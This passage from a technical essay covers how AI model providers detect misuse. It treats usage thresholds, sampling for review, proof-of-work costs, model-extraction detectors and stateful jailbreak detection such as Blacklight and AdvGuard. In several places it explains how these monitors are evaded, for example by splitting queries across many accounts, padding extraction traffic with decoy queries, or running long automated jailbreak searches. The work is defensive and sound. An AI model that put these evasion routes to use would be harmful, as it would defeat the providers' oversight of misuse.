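With a median of 10 queries a day and σ = 2, the mean is about 74 and the standard deviation about 541, so a threshold three standard deviations above the mean is about 1,697 queries a day. On a log scale, that threshold is 2.57 standard deviations above the mean, and 0.51 per cent of accounts exceed it. The rule now flags about 51,000 accounts in ten million, nearly four times as many as expected, all of them only for heavy use. A σ of 2 isn't extreme, because it gives the top 1 per cent of accounts about 37 per cent of the queries, and Alibaba's business traffic is more concentrated than that.

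The same threshold is also too high to catch many probers. An account that sent 1,500 variations of a refused request every day would stay below it.

Very large accounts make this worse by raising the threshold meant to catch them. In the earlier example of ten accounts, nine sent 10 queries each and one sent 910. The mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 270, so a threshold three standard deviations above the mean is exactly 910, and the heavy account doesn't exceed it. It wouldn't have exceeded the threshold by sending more queries either, because when the other nine accounts send equal numbers, the heaviest of the ten is always exactly three standard deviations above the mean.

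The problem is milder in large populations. If 9,999 accounts send 10 queries each and one sends a million, the threshold is about 30,000. The rule catches the account that sent a million, but it would miss another that sent 20,000, which is 2,000 times the normal amount. Under a Pareto distribution with infinite variance, the threshold can jump whenever a new, very large customer arrives.

### Thresholds for heavy-tailed use

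One remedy is to apply the three-standard-deviation rule to the logarithm of each account's query count. For the log-normal example, this moves the threshold to about 4,034 queries a day and brings the number of flags back to 13,500. But the remedy relies on the distribution being log-normal. The logarithm of a Pareto variable has an exponential distribution, whose mean and standard deviation are both 1/a, so the rule flags e^(−4), or 1.8 per cent, of accounts whatever the exponent.

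A provider can use a quantile as the alarm threshold, flagging, say, the busiest 0.1 per cent of accounts, without assuming a shape for the distribution of use. *FourStat* (2026), a paper on detecting anomalies in data over time, recommends this approach for skewed or heavy-tailed scores, where it finds fixed rules unreliable.

| Rule, applied to ten million accounts | Flags if log-normal (σ = 2) | Flags if Pareto (a = 1.5) |
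|---|---|---|
| Mean plus three standard deviations | 51,000 | No stable threshold |
| The same rule on logarithms | 13,500 | 183,000 |
| Busiest 0.1 per cent | 10,000 | 10,000 |

A quantile rule produces the same number of flags whether the service has no probers or thousands, so it controls the reviewers' workload but doesn't measure how much probing there is. It also doesn't show why an account ranks so high. In *Just confused on usage in this new plan*, a thread on the support forum of the coding tool Cursor, someone who appeared to be on the company's staff told a customer that their usage was exceptional even compared with the top 0.1 per cent. It averaged one request every 90 seconds, day and night, and the staff member suggested automation or a shared account. The customer answered that they had logged in only from home and the office, and had bought the most expensive plan because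 they used the product heavily. The number of requests is consistent with either explanation.

Comparing customers with similar ones removes some of these false alarms. A single token threshold for all Copilot users would mostly flag those who give the agent long jobs. Separate thresholds would fix that if each group were large enough. The busiest 0.1 per cent of a group of 500 accounts is half an account, which is too little to set a threshold from. The provider must also group accounts correctly, and a prober that resembles a large business would get a large business's threshold.

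A detector can instead compare an account with its own past. A company that has sent 50,000 translation requests a day for a year is less suspicious than one that went from 50 to 50,000 overnight. OpenAI applies a version of this rule to protect its capacity. It advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to grow by no more than 50 per cent every 15 minutes, and it can refuse requests that arrive too quickly even from accounts within their other limits. This comparison can miss probers who use new accounts, which have no past to compare with, or who increase their volume slowly enough for it to look normal.

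Extreme-value theory offers a way to set a threshold for events rarer than most of those in the data. *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024) compares it to the central limit theorem, which describes how averages behave, except that it describes extremes. In the method called peaks over threshold, the provider first chooses a high starting point u, such as the 98th percentile of queries per account. It then fits a curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the amounts by which accounts exceed u. The curve has a scale β and a shape ξ, which is 1/a when the tail is Pareto with exponent a. If a share p of accounts exceeds u, the threshold that only a smaller share α should exceed is

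u + (β/ξ)·[(p/α)^ξ − 1].

Suppose that 2 per cent of accounts send more than 1,000 queries a day, that β is 800, and that the provider wants to flag one account in 10,000. The threshold is about 22,000 queries a day if ξ is 0.5 and about 41,000 if ξ is 0.67. As ξ approaches zero and the tail becomes exponential, the threshold falls to about 5,200. The threshold therefore depends heavily on ξ, which takes a lot of data to estimate well.

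*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) fits the curve to the top 2 per cent of its scores and requires at least 30 values above the starting point. With 30 values and a true ξ of 0.5, the standard error of the estimate would be about 0.27, so a range of one standard error either side of 0.5 would include every case above except the exponential one. A provider with ten million accounts would have 200,000 values in the top 2 per cent, so sampling error would hardly matter for the whole population, but it could matter for a small group of customers.

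The spacecraft method also recalculates its threshold for each new stretch of data, changing it by at most 5 per cent each time. This prevents one strange period from moving the threshold sharply, but it doesn't prevent slow drift, since a threshold that rises by 5 per cent each time doubles in 15 steps. *Beyond Static Thresholds* (2025) applies the same theory to surges of signalling traffic in mobile networks. With query counts, an actor who suspects there is a threshold can stay below it. Every method in this section that measures only volume would fail to flag an account that sends 30 queries a day, even if a thousand other accounts were sending similar queries for the same actor.

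### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a service has ten million accounts, of which 1,000 are adversarial. A detector flags 99 per cent of the adversarial accounts and 0.1 per cent of the innocent ones. It therefore flags 990 adversarial accounts and 9,999 innocent ones. Only 990 of its 10,989 flags are correct, a precision of 9 per cent.

In general, with a base rate b, a detection rate d and a false-positive rate f,

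precision = b·d / [b·d + (1 − b)·f].

Raising the detection rate to 100 per cent would lift precision only from 9.0 to 9.1 per cent. Reducing false positives would raise it much more. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 for half the flags to be correct, and to about one in 91,000 for nine-tenths to be correct.

Neglecting the base rate is a familiar mistake in computer security. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces warnings about it to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson, and argues that researchers still lack a clear idea of how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for attackers who misuse software already installed on a victim's computer. It produced far more false positives than the researchers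 had expected, and they later attributed this to the base rate.

They still preferred having analysts sift through extra false alarms to missing real attacks. A model provider would need enough reviewers to make the same choice. If each review took ten minutes, the 10,989 flags from a single run of the detector would take about 1,830 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. If the detector ran every day and its errors were independent from day to day, an innocent account would have a 31 per cent chance of being flagged at least once within a year. In practice, the same busy accounts would probably be flagged repeatedly.

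A second check can help if it uses different evidence. Suppose that a test of the query text, applied only to flagged accounts, also flags 90 per cent of the adversarial ones and 1 per cent of the innocent ones. That leaves 891 correct flags and about 100 false ones, a precision of 90 per cent. The gain would be much smaller if both tests made the same mistakes, for instance by reacting to the repetition in a company's template.

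### Choosing which queries to review

Reviewers can read only a small fraction of the traffic, so the provider must choose a sample. The simplest method gives every query the same chance of selection, so each account appears in the sample in proportion to its traffic. On Alibaba's cloud, a small minority of API customers would supply most of the sample.

If the sampling rate is s, the chance of seeing at least one query from an account that sends n queries is 1 − (1 − s)^n. The last column gives the chance of seeing at least two, the minimum needed to notice repetition.

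| Queries from the account | Seen at least once at a 1% rate | Seen at least twice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 60 | 45% | 12% |
| 300 | 95% | 80% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Uniform sampling therefore misses light accounts, but it works better on a campaign as a whole. If 1,000 colluding accounts sent 60 queries each, the sample would include about 600 of their 60,000 queries. These would come from about 450 accounts, most of them appearing only once. A reviewer reading one account at a time would have little reason to connect them, though someone comparing the texts across accounts might.

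Reviewers can also choose accounts at random and read a fixed number of queries from each. This gives light and heavy accounts equal weight, which can change the results considerably, as it did for fiction in WildChat. But if they read 20 queries from each account, they would almost certainly miss a few hundred harmful ones among a million from a large business or relay. They would also miss most of the rare probers in the base-rate example, where a random 100,000 of the ten million accounts would include about ten of the 1,000 adversarial ones.

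A compromise is to make each account's share of the sample proportional to the square root of the number of queries it sends. In the ten-account example, sampling queries uniformly would take 91 per cent of the sample from the heavy account, and sampling accounts equally would take 10 per cent. The square-root rule would take about 51 per cent, so reviewers would look closely at the heavy account and still see some queries from the others.

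Risk-weighted sampling sends reviewers a larger share of the queries that a classifier scores as risky. A provider might sample half of those and one in 1,000 of the rest. Reviewers then find far more misuse of known kinds per hour of reading, but they rarely see anything the classifier doesn't recognise, such as Anthropic's data-analyst prompt. If the provider then trains the classifier on what reviewers found, it can keep missing the same things, because the new training data contain few examples of them.

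Reviewing a small random sample of low-scoring queries helps with this and also lets the provider estimate total misuse. Each reviewed query is weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a harmful query from a group sampled at one in 1,000 represents about 1,000 harmful queries, while one from a group sampled at one in two represents two. The estimate is unbiased only if every query had some chance of selection, and it is noisy when most of the total comes from one or two harmful queries in the sample.

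### Making suspicious queries cost more

A provider that isn't confident enough to block an account could require the user's computer to do more computation for each query. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, where the user's computer has to solve a puzzle before it receives an answer. They used HashCash, a version of which also underlies bitcoin mining. The server sends a string of characters, and the user's computer looks for an ending that gives the string a hash (a fixed-length numerical fingerprint) beginning with k zero bits. The only known method is trial and error, which takes 2^k attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the expected work. The server can check the solution with a single calculation.

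The system made the puzzle harder for accounts whose queries seemed to reveal more than usual about the training data. To measure this, it had 50 to 250 "teacher" models, trained on the provider's data, vote on the answer to each query. The more the teachers disagreed, the more the answer revealed about that data. The system added up these estimates for each account and compared the total with what an ordinary user would have reached after the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the puzzle rose exponentially with the difference.

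Dziedzic and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers. The figures below are for one that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4 per cent accuracy.

| Source of the queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of a copy trained on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user with real digits | 10,000 | 73.6 s | 83.9 s | 98.4% |
| Attacker with unrelated photographs | 10,000 | 73.6 s | 21,283 s | 98.7% |
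| Attacker with synthetic images | 2 million | 14,375 s | 276,904 s | 95.2% |
| Attacker with real digits | 8,000 | 58.9 s | 67.1 s | 99.5% |

The puzzles made the attack with unrelated photographs take almost 300 times as long and slowed the ordinary user by 14 per cent. On two other sets of images, they slowed ordinary users by 3 and 23 per cent. But the attacker who had real digits was hardly delayed and made the most accurate copy. That attacker's queries look like an ordinary user's, and the first row shows that an ordinary user's queries are enough to train a good copy. The method therefore works against people who lack realistic data, but someone copying a language model can easily write realistic prompts.

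Even the long delay is about six hours of computing, which a company that trains its own models could supply. Splitting the queries across accounts would probably shorten it, because the difficulty depends on each account's running total. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the difficulty separately for each query, but they leave the idea for future work, and it would ignore the evidence in an account's history. It is also unclear how to adapt the voting to a chatbot, because the teachers choose among a fixed set of labels, and two good answers to an open question can differ in almost every word.

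Later research still aims to increase the resources an attacker needs. *Let Them Steal* (2026) groups proof of work with defences that alter a model's answers, and argues that all of them trade accuracy for security. That criticism doesn't apply to proof of work, which leaves the answers unchanged and requires users to spend computing time. *Caliber* (2026) examines how to control the resources needed for extraction from services that return numerical scores, and *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (2025) proposes using reasoning tasks instead of proof of work to slow automated visitors to websites. The rate-limit documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mentions neither proof of work nor reasoning tasks. These companies already charge for API queries, and their published prices don't rise when an account looks suspicious.

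## Detecting model extraction within one account

Volume limits slow down someone who is copying a model, but they don't detect the copying. To do that, a provider has to examine the queries an account sends. It also has to act before the account has collected enough answers to train a copy, so the number of queries this takes matters.

### How many queries extraction takes

In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues recovered the exact parameters of simple classifiers by solving equations. Logistic regression, for example, multiplies each of d input features by a weight, adds a constant c and turns the result into a probability p, so

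log(p/(1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d + c.

If the service returns p, each query gives one linear equation in the d weights and the constant, so an attacker can solve for the whole model after d + 1 well-chosen queries, or 785 for images with 784 pixels.

This approach is now mostly of historical interest because it fails on neural networks. In *PRADA* (2018), Juuti, Szyller and colleagues tried Tramèr's methods on a network that reads handwritten digits. After about 102,400 queries, the copy agreed with the original on only 6.3 per cent of test images. Their own attack, which started from ten real images of each digit and generated the rest, reached 97.9 per cent agreement with the same number of queries.

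Other research on image classifiers used similar numbers of queries. Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2021), in *HODA*, used 50,000 queries to copy a model that sorted pictures into ten classes with 94.4 per cent accuracy. One of their attacks produced a copy with 79.9 per cent accuracy when the model returned a probability for every class, but only 66.9 per cent when it returned only the most likely class. A query count is therefore hard to interpret unless we know what each answer contains. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, propose describing an attacker by the number of queries, the data the attacker already has, and how the attacker uses the interface.

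*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered the last layer of two OpenAI language models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and estimated that recovering the same layer of gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000. This layer multiplies an internal list of H numbers by a matrix to get a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, so scores from different prompts can vary in only H independent directions. An attacker who collects enough scores can work out H and then, apart from some ambiguity, the matrix. The three OpenAI models are now old, and one layer is far from a working copy. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) did train working copies of commercial embedding models, for under $300.

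Copying a narrow skill takes fewer queries than copying everything a model can do. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) explains that general distillation needs prompts from many fields, while an actor who wants one valuable ability can use every query on it. In Khilar's *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), 3,000 queries were enough to teach a small model some school mathematics it couldn't do before. At Anthropic's lowest standard rate limits for Claude Opus 5.5, one account could collect 3,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each in about eight minutes. Real campaigns have been larger. Khilar cites one in which Google reported more than 100,000 prompts.

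### PRADA step by step

PRADA, the detector that Juuti and colleagues built, examines how an account's queries relate to one another. It works as follows.

1. The model assigns a new image to a class, such as the digit 7.
2. The detector measures the distance from that image to the earlier images it has stored for the same account and class, and records the smallest distance.
3. If this distance is above a threshold for the class, the detector stores the image for later comparisons. This keeps it from storing many near-duplicates.
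4. Once it has more than 100 recorded distances, the detector discards any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean and tests whether the rest follow a normal distribution.
5. If they fit too poorly, it raises an alarm.

The fourth step uses the Shapiro–Wilk statistic,

W = (Σ aᵢ·x₍ᵢ₎)² ÷ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²,

where x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, x̄ is the mean, and the aᵢ are constants based on what a sorted sample from a normal distribution should look like. W is close to 1 for normal data and lower for anything else. The provider chooses a threshold δ, and the alarm goes off when W falls below it.

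The method works because attackers at the time generated images by starting with a few real ones and altering them by a controlled amount. A large share of their queries therefore lay at almost the same distance from an earlier query, which put spikes in the distribution of distances. The table shows how many queries each attack sent before triggering the alarm.

| Model and threshold | False alarms | Tramèr's attack | An attack by Papernot and colleagues | Juuti's main attack | Juuti's colour-changing attack |
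|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, δ = 0.96 | 0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | Not tested |
| Road signs, δ = 0.87 | 0% | 5,020 | 430 | Missed | 550 |
| Road signs, δ = 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | Missed | 480 |
| Road signs, δ = 0.94 | 0.1%, excluding image sequences | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

An alarm after 130 queries can come too late to prevent much of the copying. The first 100 queries were real images of digits, and a copy trained on them alone agreed with the original 83 per cent of the time. On road signs, which are harder to learn, the equivalent figure was 32 per cent. After about 110,000 queries, Juuti's main attack reached only 48 per cent and the colour-changing attack 63 per cent, so at least half of that agreement was present before any alarm.

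The false-alarm rates are calculated per 50-query stretch, so a customer who sends 6,000 queries has 120 chances to set off the alarm. The last row of the table also leaves out an important case. Juuti and colleagues simulated a car that photographs each road sign 30 times as it approaches. Pictures of the same sign are close together and pictures of different signs are far apart, so the distances don't look normally distributed, and a threshold of 0.94 produced many false alarms.

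The detector relies on ordinary customers' distances being roughly normally distributed. Juuti and colleagues justify this with a mathematical result about the distance between two random points in a bounded space, but PRADA records the distance to the nearest earlier point, which that result doesn't cover. The assumption therefore rests on what they observed in several image collections, and the car shows that it can fail for an innocent user.

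An attacker who knows the method can also try to hide the spikes among useless queries. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this would take three to ten useless queries for every useful one, and found such queries difficult to produce. PRADA is also weak against attackers who send ordinary photographs from a public collection instead of altering images, which is known as a Knockoff Nets attack. When Sadeghzadeh and colleagues tested PRADA on their ten-class model, it caught more than 94 per cent of attackers who altered images, after 500 queries each. It caught under 5 per cent of those who sent ordinary photographs, even though their copies of the model were about twice as accurate as the other attackers' copies. *D-ADD* (2025) also found PRADA insensitive to this kind of attack.

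### Similarity and difficulty

SEAT, which Zhang, Chen and Wagner published in 2021, counts pairs of similar queries within an account. It measures similarity by comparing image embeddings from a network trained to keep slightly altered versions of an image close together. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes the underlying idea as a difference in "similarity structure" between extraction queries and ordinary ones. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) reports that SEAT flagged fewer than 0.05 per cent of innocent accounts in its original tests, which covered 13 sets of images. Attackers who adapted to SEAT needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts. Like PRADA, SEAT can miss an attacker who sends a varied collection of photographs, because the collection contains few similar pairs.

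HODA avoids this problem by measuring how difficult each query is for the model. While training a classifier, the provider saves copies of it at, say, 11 points. The hardness of an image is the number of the first copy after which its label stays the same, so an image whose label keeps changing until late in training is hard. HODA uses only the labels that the copies assign, so it doesn't need the correct labels.

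For each account, HODA counts how many images fall at each level of hardness. It then compares this histogram U with the average histogram N for normal images:

distance = 1 − Cov(N, U) ÷ (σ_N·σ_U).

The fraction is the ordinary correlation coefficient, so the distance is 0 for histograms of the same shape and can reach 2. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues drew 40,000 sequences of normal images and used the largest distance as the alarm threshold. Even when attack images look nothing like one another, most are hard for the model because they resemble nothing in its training data.

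Sadeghzadeh and colleagues compared HODA with PRADA and with VarDetect, the detector from *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (2021). VarDetect compares an account's images with normal ones after compressing both. The results below are for the ten-class model, with 10,000 simulated innocent users and 10,000 simulated attackers of each kind.

| Detector | Queries seen per account | Innocent users flagged | Attackers caught: altered images | Attackers caught: ordinary photographs |
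|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 500 | 0.05% | 94–97% | 2–4% |
| VarDetect | 500 | 0.13% | 100% | 74–100% |
| HODA, 11 saved copies | 100 | 0.02% | 100% | 100% |

HODA also needs little storage. It keeps 11 counts for each customer, while PRADA keeps between one and 30 megabytes of images for each busy customer. But HODA requires the provider to run 11 models on every query.

The test favoured HODA in one respect, because the simulated innocent users sent images from the same collection as the model's training data. Real customers' images would match that data less closely. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues tried one other source of innocent images and called the results decent. They also simulated attackers who hid their attack among normal images, which made up 90 per cent of their queries, so they had to send ten times as many queries as usual. HODA still caught most of these attackers if it saw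 enough queries, but it remained unreliable against the photograph attacks on the ten-class model.

Several later detectors also look for queries unlike the training data. *SAME* (2023) hides part of each image and checks how well a network trained on the provider's data can reconstruct the image. *FDINet* (2023) measures how far a query's internal features lie from those of the training images, and needs 50 queries to raise an alarm.

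### What changes for language models

A chatbot answers in free text rather than with a label from a fixed list, so HODA has no single label to follow through training. A large language model is also trained on text about almost every subject, so a prompt's difference from the training data is weak evidence of its purpose. People who distil language models mostly use ordinary questions, and *DistillGuard* (2026) describes distillation queries as indistinguishable from legitimate ones from the provider's side.

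Liu, Guo and Dong tested the older detectors on text. They took extraction queries from four published attacks, which used medical questions, prompts built from a template and sentences from Wikipedia. For ordinary traffic, they used film reviews, news stories, reading-comprehension questions and medical questions from WildChat. In its original form, PRADA flagged 51.6 per cent of innocent accounts and 49.0 per cent of attackers, which is slightly worse than chance. SEAT flagged 14.3 per cent of innocent accounts and 15.0 per cent of attackers.

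Liu, Guo and Dong improved detection by resetting the detectors' thresholds using ordinary text and making them react to deviations in either direction. When SEAT reacted to too few similar pairs as well as too many, its detection of pure extraction traffic rose from 64 to 100 per cent, but its false positives also rose, from 7 to 13 per cent. Presumably, prompts from one template resemble each other more than ordinary queries do, while sentences from an encyclopaedia resemble each other less than film reviews do.

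Their own detector uses maximum mean discrepancy. It measures the average similarity between the account's queries and a reference set of ordinary queries, then compares this with the average similarity within each group. If the two groups come from the same distribution, these averages should be about equal. When tested on batches of 1,500 queries, the detector flagged all the batches that contained only extraction queries and 0.3 per cent of the ordinary batches.

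That is a strong result, but the ordinary batches were random samples from the same pool as the reference set. A real account, such as a law firm's, would send queries that differ from a random sample of everybody's, and the test doesn't show how often the detector would flag such an account. When Khilar ran a version of this test on whole weeks of real chat, it gave false alarms in 11.6 per cent of weeks, against a target of 1 per cent. The number of queries is also a problem, because an account that has sent 1,500 already has half the training set that Khilar's small model used.

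Some innocent customers send the same queries a distiller would. Companies often test a model on a benchmark, a standard set of questions, before they buy it or after an update. Khilar simulated harmless users who worked through a set of school mathematics problems from three or ten accounts. These users set off the alarm in about 80 per cent of weeks, as often as distillation did, because the detector was reacting to an unusual concentration of mathematics, which both groups had.

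### Combining several signals

A provider can look for more specific signs of extraction than an unusual mix of topics. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum have described most of the signs below, but legitimate use can look similar in each case.

| Sign in an account's queries | Why copying produces it | Who else produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow range of topics | The actor wants one skill | Specialised products, such as a legal search tool |
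| One template with changing contents | Software writes the prompts in bulk | Translation and data-entry jobs |
| Requests for written-out reasoning | Reasoning is valuable training data | Tutoring apps |
| Grading of other models' answers | Grades can guide a copy's training | Teams that test their own chatbots |

Juuti and colleagues describe an earlier detector for decision trees that raised an alarm when an account's queries covered too much of the space of possible inputs. They expected many false alarms because ordinary customers' queries can also cover a wide range.

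To combine such signs, a provider would first turn them into numbers for each account. It could measure the range of topics from the spread of the account's embeddings, and templates from the share of prompts that are identical once the changing parts are removed. A text classifier could mark the prompts that ask for reasoning or grading. If the signs were independent, the provider could then add up the evidence:

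log odds = log(b/(1 − b)) + log r₁ + log r₂ + log r₃ + …

Here b is the base rate, and each r is how many times more common a sign is among extractors than among innocent accounts.

Suppose one account in 10,000 is an extractor, and an account shows three signs, with likelihood ratios of 20 for templates, 10 for narrow topics and 15 for grading. The ratios multiply to 3,000, which gives a 23 per cent chance that the account is an extractor. That would justify a closer look, though probably not a ban.

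In practice, however, these signs tend to occur together. A team that tests its chatbot every night uses a template, stays on one topic and asks for grades, all for the same reason. If, among accounts with the other two signs, grading were only 1.5 times as common for extractors as for other users, the probability of extraction would fall to about 3 per cent. A classifier that learns its weights from past cases can account for much of this correlation if those cases include enough innocent testing teams.

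### Dividing the queries among many accounts

All these methods need enough queries from one account. PRADA doesn't run its test until it has more than 100 distances, so an actor who sent 3,000 queries from 50 accounts, 60 from each, would never trigger it. Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that enough accounts will defeat their detector. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues assume that each user has one account tied to an email address or phone number.

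Detectors without a fixed minimum also get weaker when an actor spreads queries over many accounts. Suppose ordinary users ask for written-out reasoning in 10 per cent of their queries and a campaign does so in 20 per cent. An account that sends 3,000 queries for the campaign makes about 600 such requests, compared with about 300 for an ordinary account of that size. The difference is 18 standard deviations, far too large to be chance. If the actor spreads the same queries over 100 accounts, each sends 30 queries and makes about six such requests, compared with the usual three. About 7 per cent of ordinary accounts would reach six by chance.

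Spreading queries across accounts weakens similarity-based detection even more. If all 3,000 queries come from one account, a detector like SEAT can compare all of the about 4.5 million pairs they form. If the queries are split evenly across 100 accounts, each account has only 435 pairs, or 43,500 in total. The remaining pairs, more than 99 per cent of the original total, join queries from different accounts, so a per-account detector never compares them.

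Khilar tested detectors by adding simulated campaigns of 50 accounts to real chat logs. The accounts sent about 1,640 queries a week in total, so each was about as busy as a typical user. Detectors that judged accounts one at a time caught at most 1 per cent of the campaigns, while a detector that compared accounts caught up to 93 per cent of the campaigns made up of mathematics questions.

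## Detecting repeated attempts to get past safeguards

Someone trying to copy a model mostly asks ordinary questions and gets answers, whereas someone looking for a jailbreak mostly fails. They send a request that the safeguards block, change a few words and try again, so the log fills with near-identical queries, many of which the model refuses or a classifier flags.

Innocent users can show the same signs as people trying to get past safeguards. Coding agents such as Copilot's retry after errors, and a nurse's questions about overdoses may be flagged repeatedly. But a long search for a way past the safeguards gives the provider many chances to notice it.

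### How many attempts a search takes

The number of attempts an attacker needs depends heavily on the defence. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) allowed automated attacks 12 calls for each of 50 dangerous biology questions. The most successful jailbreak methods got correct answers to 89 per cent of the questions from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 19 per cent from GPT-5.

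Classifiers separate from the model can make attackers search much longer for a weakness. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check both what users send to Claude and what it answers. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a digest on the forum LessWrong, reports that testers found 0.019 serious weaknesses per thousand queries in the older version of the system and 0.009 in the newer one, or about one per 53,000 queries and one per 111,000. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which introduced the newer version, reports a 2.2-fold reduction per attempt.

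Automated searches can be even longer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, searched for a jailbreak that would work on many harmful questions. Its paper *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) reports that this took about 660,000 queries against Constitutional Classifiers, at a cost of about $330, and 800,000 against the input classifier for GPT-5, at about $210. At Anthropic's lowest standard rate limit for Claude Opus 5.5, one account could send 660,000 queries in under three hours, so neither the price nor the rate limit would do much to prevent such a search.

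The flags would be a bigger obstacle. AISI used accounts exempt from bans and notes that repeated flags would probably have got a standard account closed. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, the conference paper on the same work, reports that the search produced a relatively large number of flags. AISI advises developers to add batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions. It doubts that better classifiers would be enough if they still judged each interaction separately.

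Once someone has a jailbreak, more attempts don't always help much. Against Constitutional Classifiers, AISI's jailbreak produced answers that scored 25.5 per cent on average for harmful detail. Taking the best of 50 answers to each question raised the average only to 39.9 per cent.

### Measuring the distance to earlier queries

Many detectors of repeated attempts were designed for image classifiers. The attacker wants an adversarial example, an image with changes that a person would hardly notice but that make the classifier give the wrong label. An attacker who can't see inside the classifier has to send many slightly different versions of an image and learn from the labels it returns.

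Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a detector that works as follows.

1. The detector keeps a record of each account's recent queries.
2. A neural network E turns each image into an embedding.
3. When a new image x arrives, the detector finds the k stored images closest to it, x₁ to x_k, and averages their distances:

d(x) = (1/k)·Σ ‖E(x) − E(xᵢ)‖

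4. If the average is below a threshold, the detector flags the query.

Comparing raw pixels is unreliable because rotating or shifting a picture slightly can change almost every pixel, as *AdvQDet* (2024), a paper on a later detector, also points out. Chen, Carlini and Wagner therefore trained their network to give such variations similar embeddings, which also take less space than the images.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold to flag 0.1 per cent of ordinary images. At that rate, a customer who sent 1,000 ordinary images would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one flag if the errors were independent. They suggest banning an account after a detection, either immediately or after a random delay that makes it harder to tell which query triggered the ban. They acknowledge that a real service may need a lower false-positive rate.

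They measured success by the number of accounts an attacker would need, since each detection closes one. The detector needs k earlier queries to compare against and clears its record after each detection, so it can flag at most one query in every k + 1. With k = 50, an attack that took 10,000 queries would use up about 196 accounts. But the detector would flag fewer than 2 per cent of those queries and the model would answer the rest, so an attacker with enough accounts could continue the attack from a new account after each detection.

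### Comparing fingerprints across all users

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) addressed this weakness by comparing each query with recent queries from every account. The system hashes randomised samples of an image's content, and the hashes together form a fingerprint. Two versions of the same picture share most of their hashes, while unrelated pictures share few. Blacklight flags a query if its fingerprint shares enough hashes with any earlier one.

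Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on five kinds of attack that usually take thousands of queries. It detected four of them after two to six queries, and the fifth after fewer than 40 on average. For the first four, it flagged more than 90 per cent of the attack's queries, while the detector by Chen and colleagues flagged fewer than 2 per cent. When the classifier refused to answer flagged queries and the attacker kept trying, no attack succeeded against Blacklight, while 78 to 100 per cent succeeded against the older detector.

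The records take up fairly little storage. An embedding of 384 numbers takes about 1.5 kilobytes, and a fingerprint of 50 hashes, at 32 bytes each, would take about 1.6. For ChatGPT's 18 billion messages a week in 2025, either would come to roughly 4 terabytes a day. Li and colleagues suggest deleting the data every day or two, which limits the total.

Searching the records is harder. An exact search would compare each new embedding with all 2.6 billion from the past day, although approximate methods can avoid most of those comparisons. Blacklight looks up hashes directly, so its average search time doesn't grow with the number of stored queries.

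Later researchers were less optimistic that these defences could withstand attackers who know about them. Feng, Hooda and colleagues gave their conclusion in the title of a 2023 paper, *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes how such defences use a similarity measure and a threshold to determine which queries are related. A looser threshold catches attackers who vary their queries more, but it also flags more innocent users.

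Text makes this trade-off worse. An adversarial image has to stay close to the original picture, so at least some of the attacker's queries must resemble each other, whereas someone attempting a jailbreak can ask for the same harmful help in completely different words. Innocent text queries are also much more alike than innocent pictures. Li and colleagues, who left language to future work, could assume that ordinary users rarely send near-identical images, but businesses often send text built from a template.

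### Mapping related queries with AdvGuard

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGuard, which applies a related idea to text. AdvGuard protects system prompts, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model before anyone uses it. A person may try to recover these instructions by asking for them outright or by piecing them together from the answers to many related questions. AdvGuard checks each query in up to five steps.

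1. A text classifier gives the query a risk score from 0 to 1, and AdvGuard blocks it if the score is above 0.8.
2. If the query passes, AdvGuard finds the most similar earlier query in the session and links the two if they are similar enough.
3. Linked queries form a cluster. The cluster's score is the sum of the similarities along its links, so it grows as the person sends more related queries.
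4. Once a cluster has 30 queries, AdvGuard uses a statistical test for outliers to check whether its score is unusually high compared with the scores of other clusters.
5. If it is, a neural network examines the pattern of links and decides whether to block the session.

The last step is there because clusters with different shapes can have the same score. Suppose a cluster has five queries joined by four links, each with a similarity of 0.8, for a score of 3.2. The links may form a chain, in which each query revises the one before, or a star, in which four queries are variations on a fifth. Neither shape proves that the queries are an attack, but the network can learn which patterns are more common in attacks.

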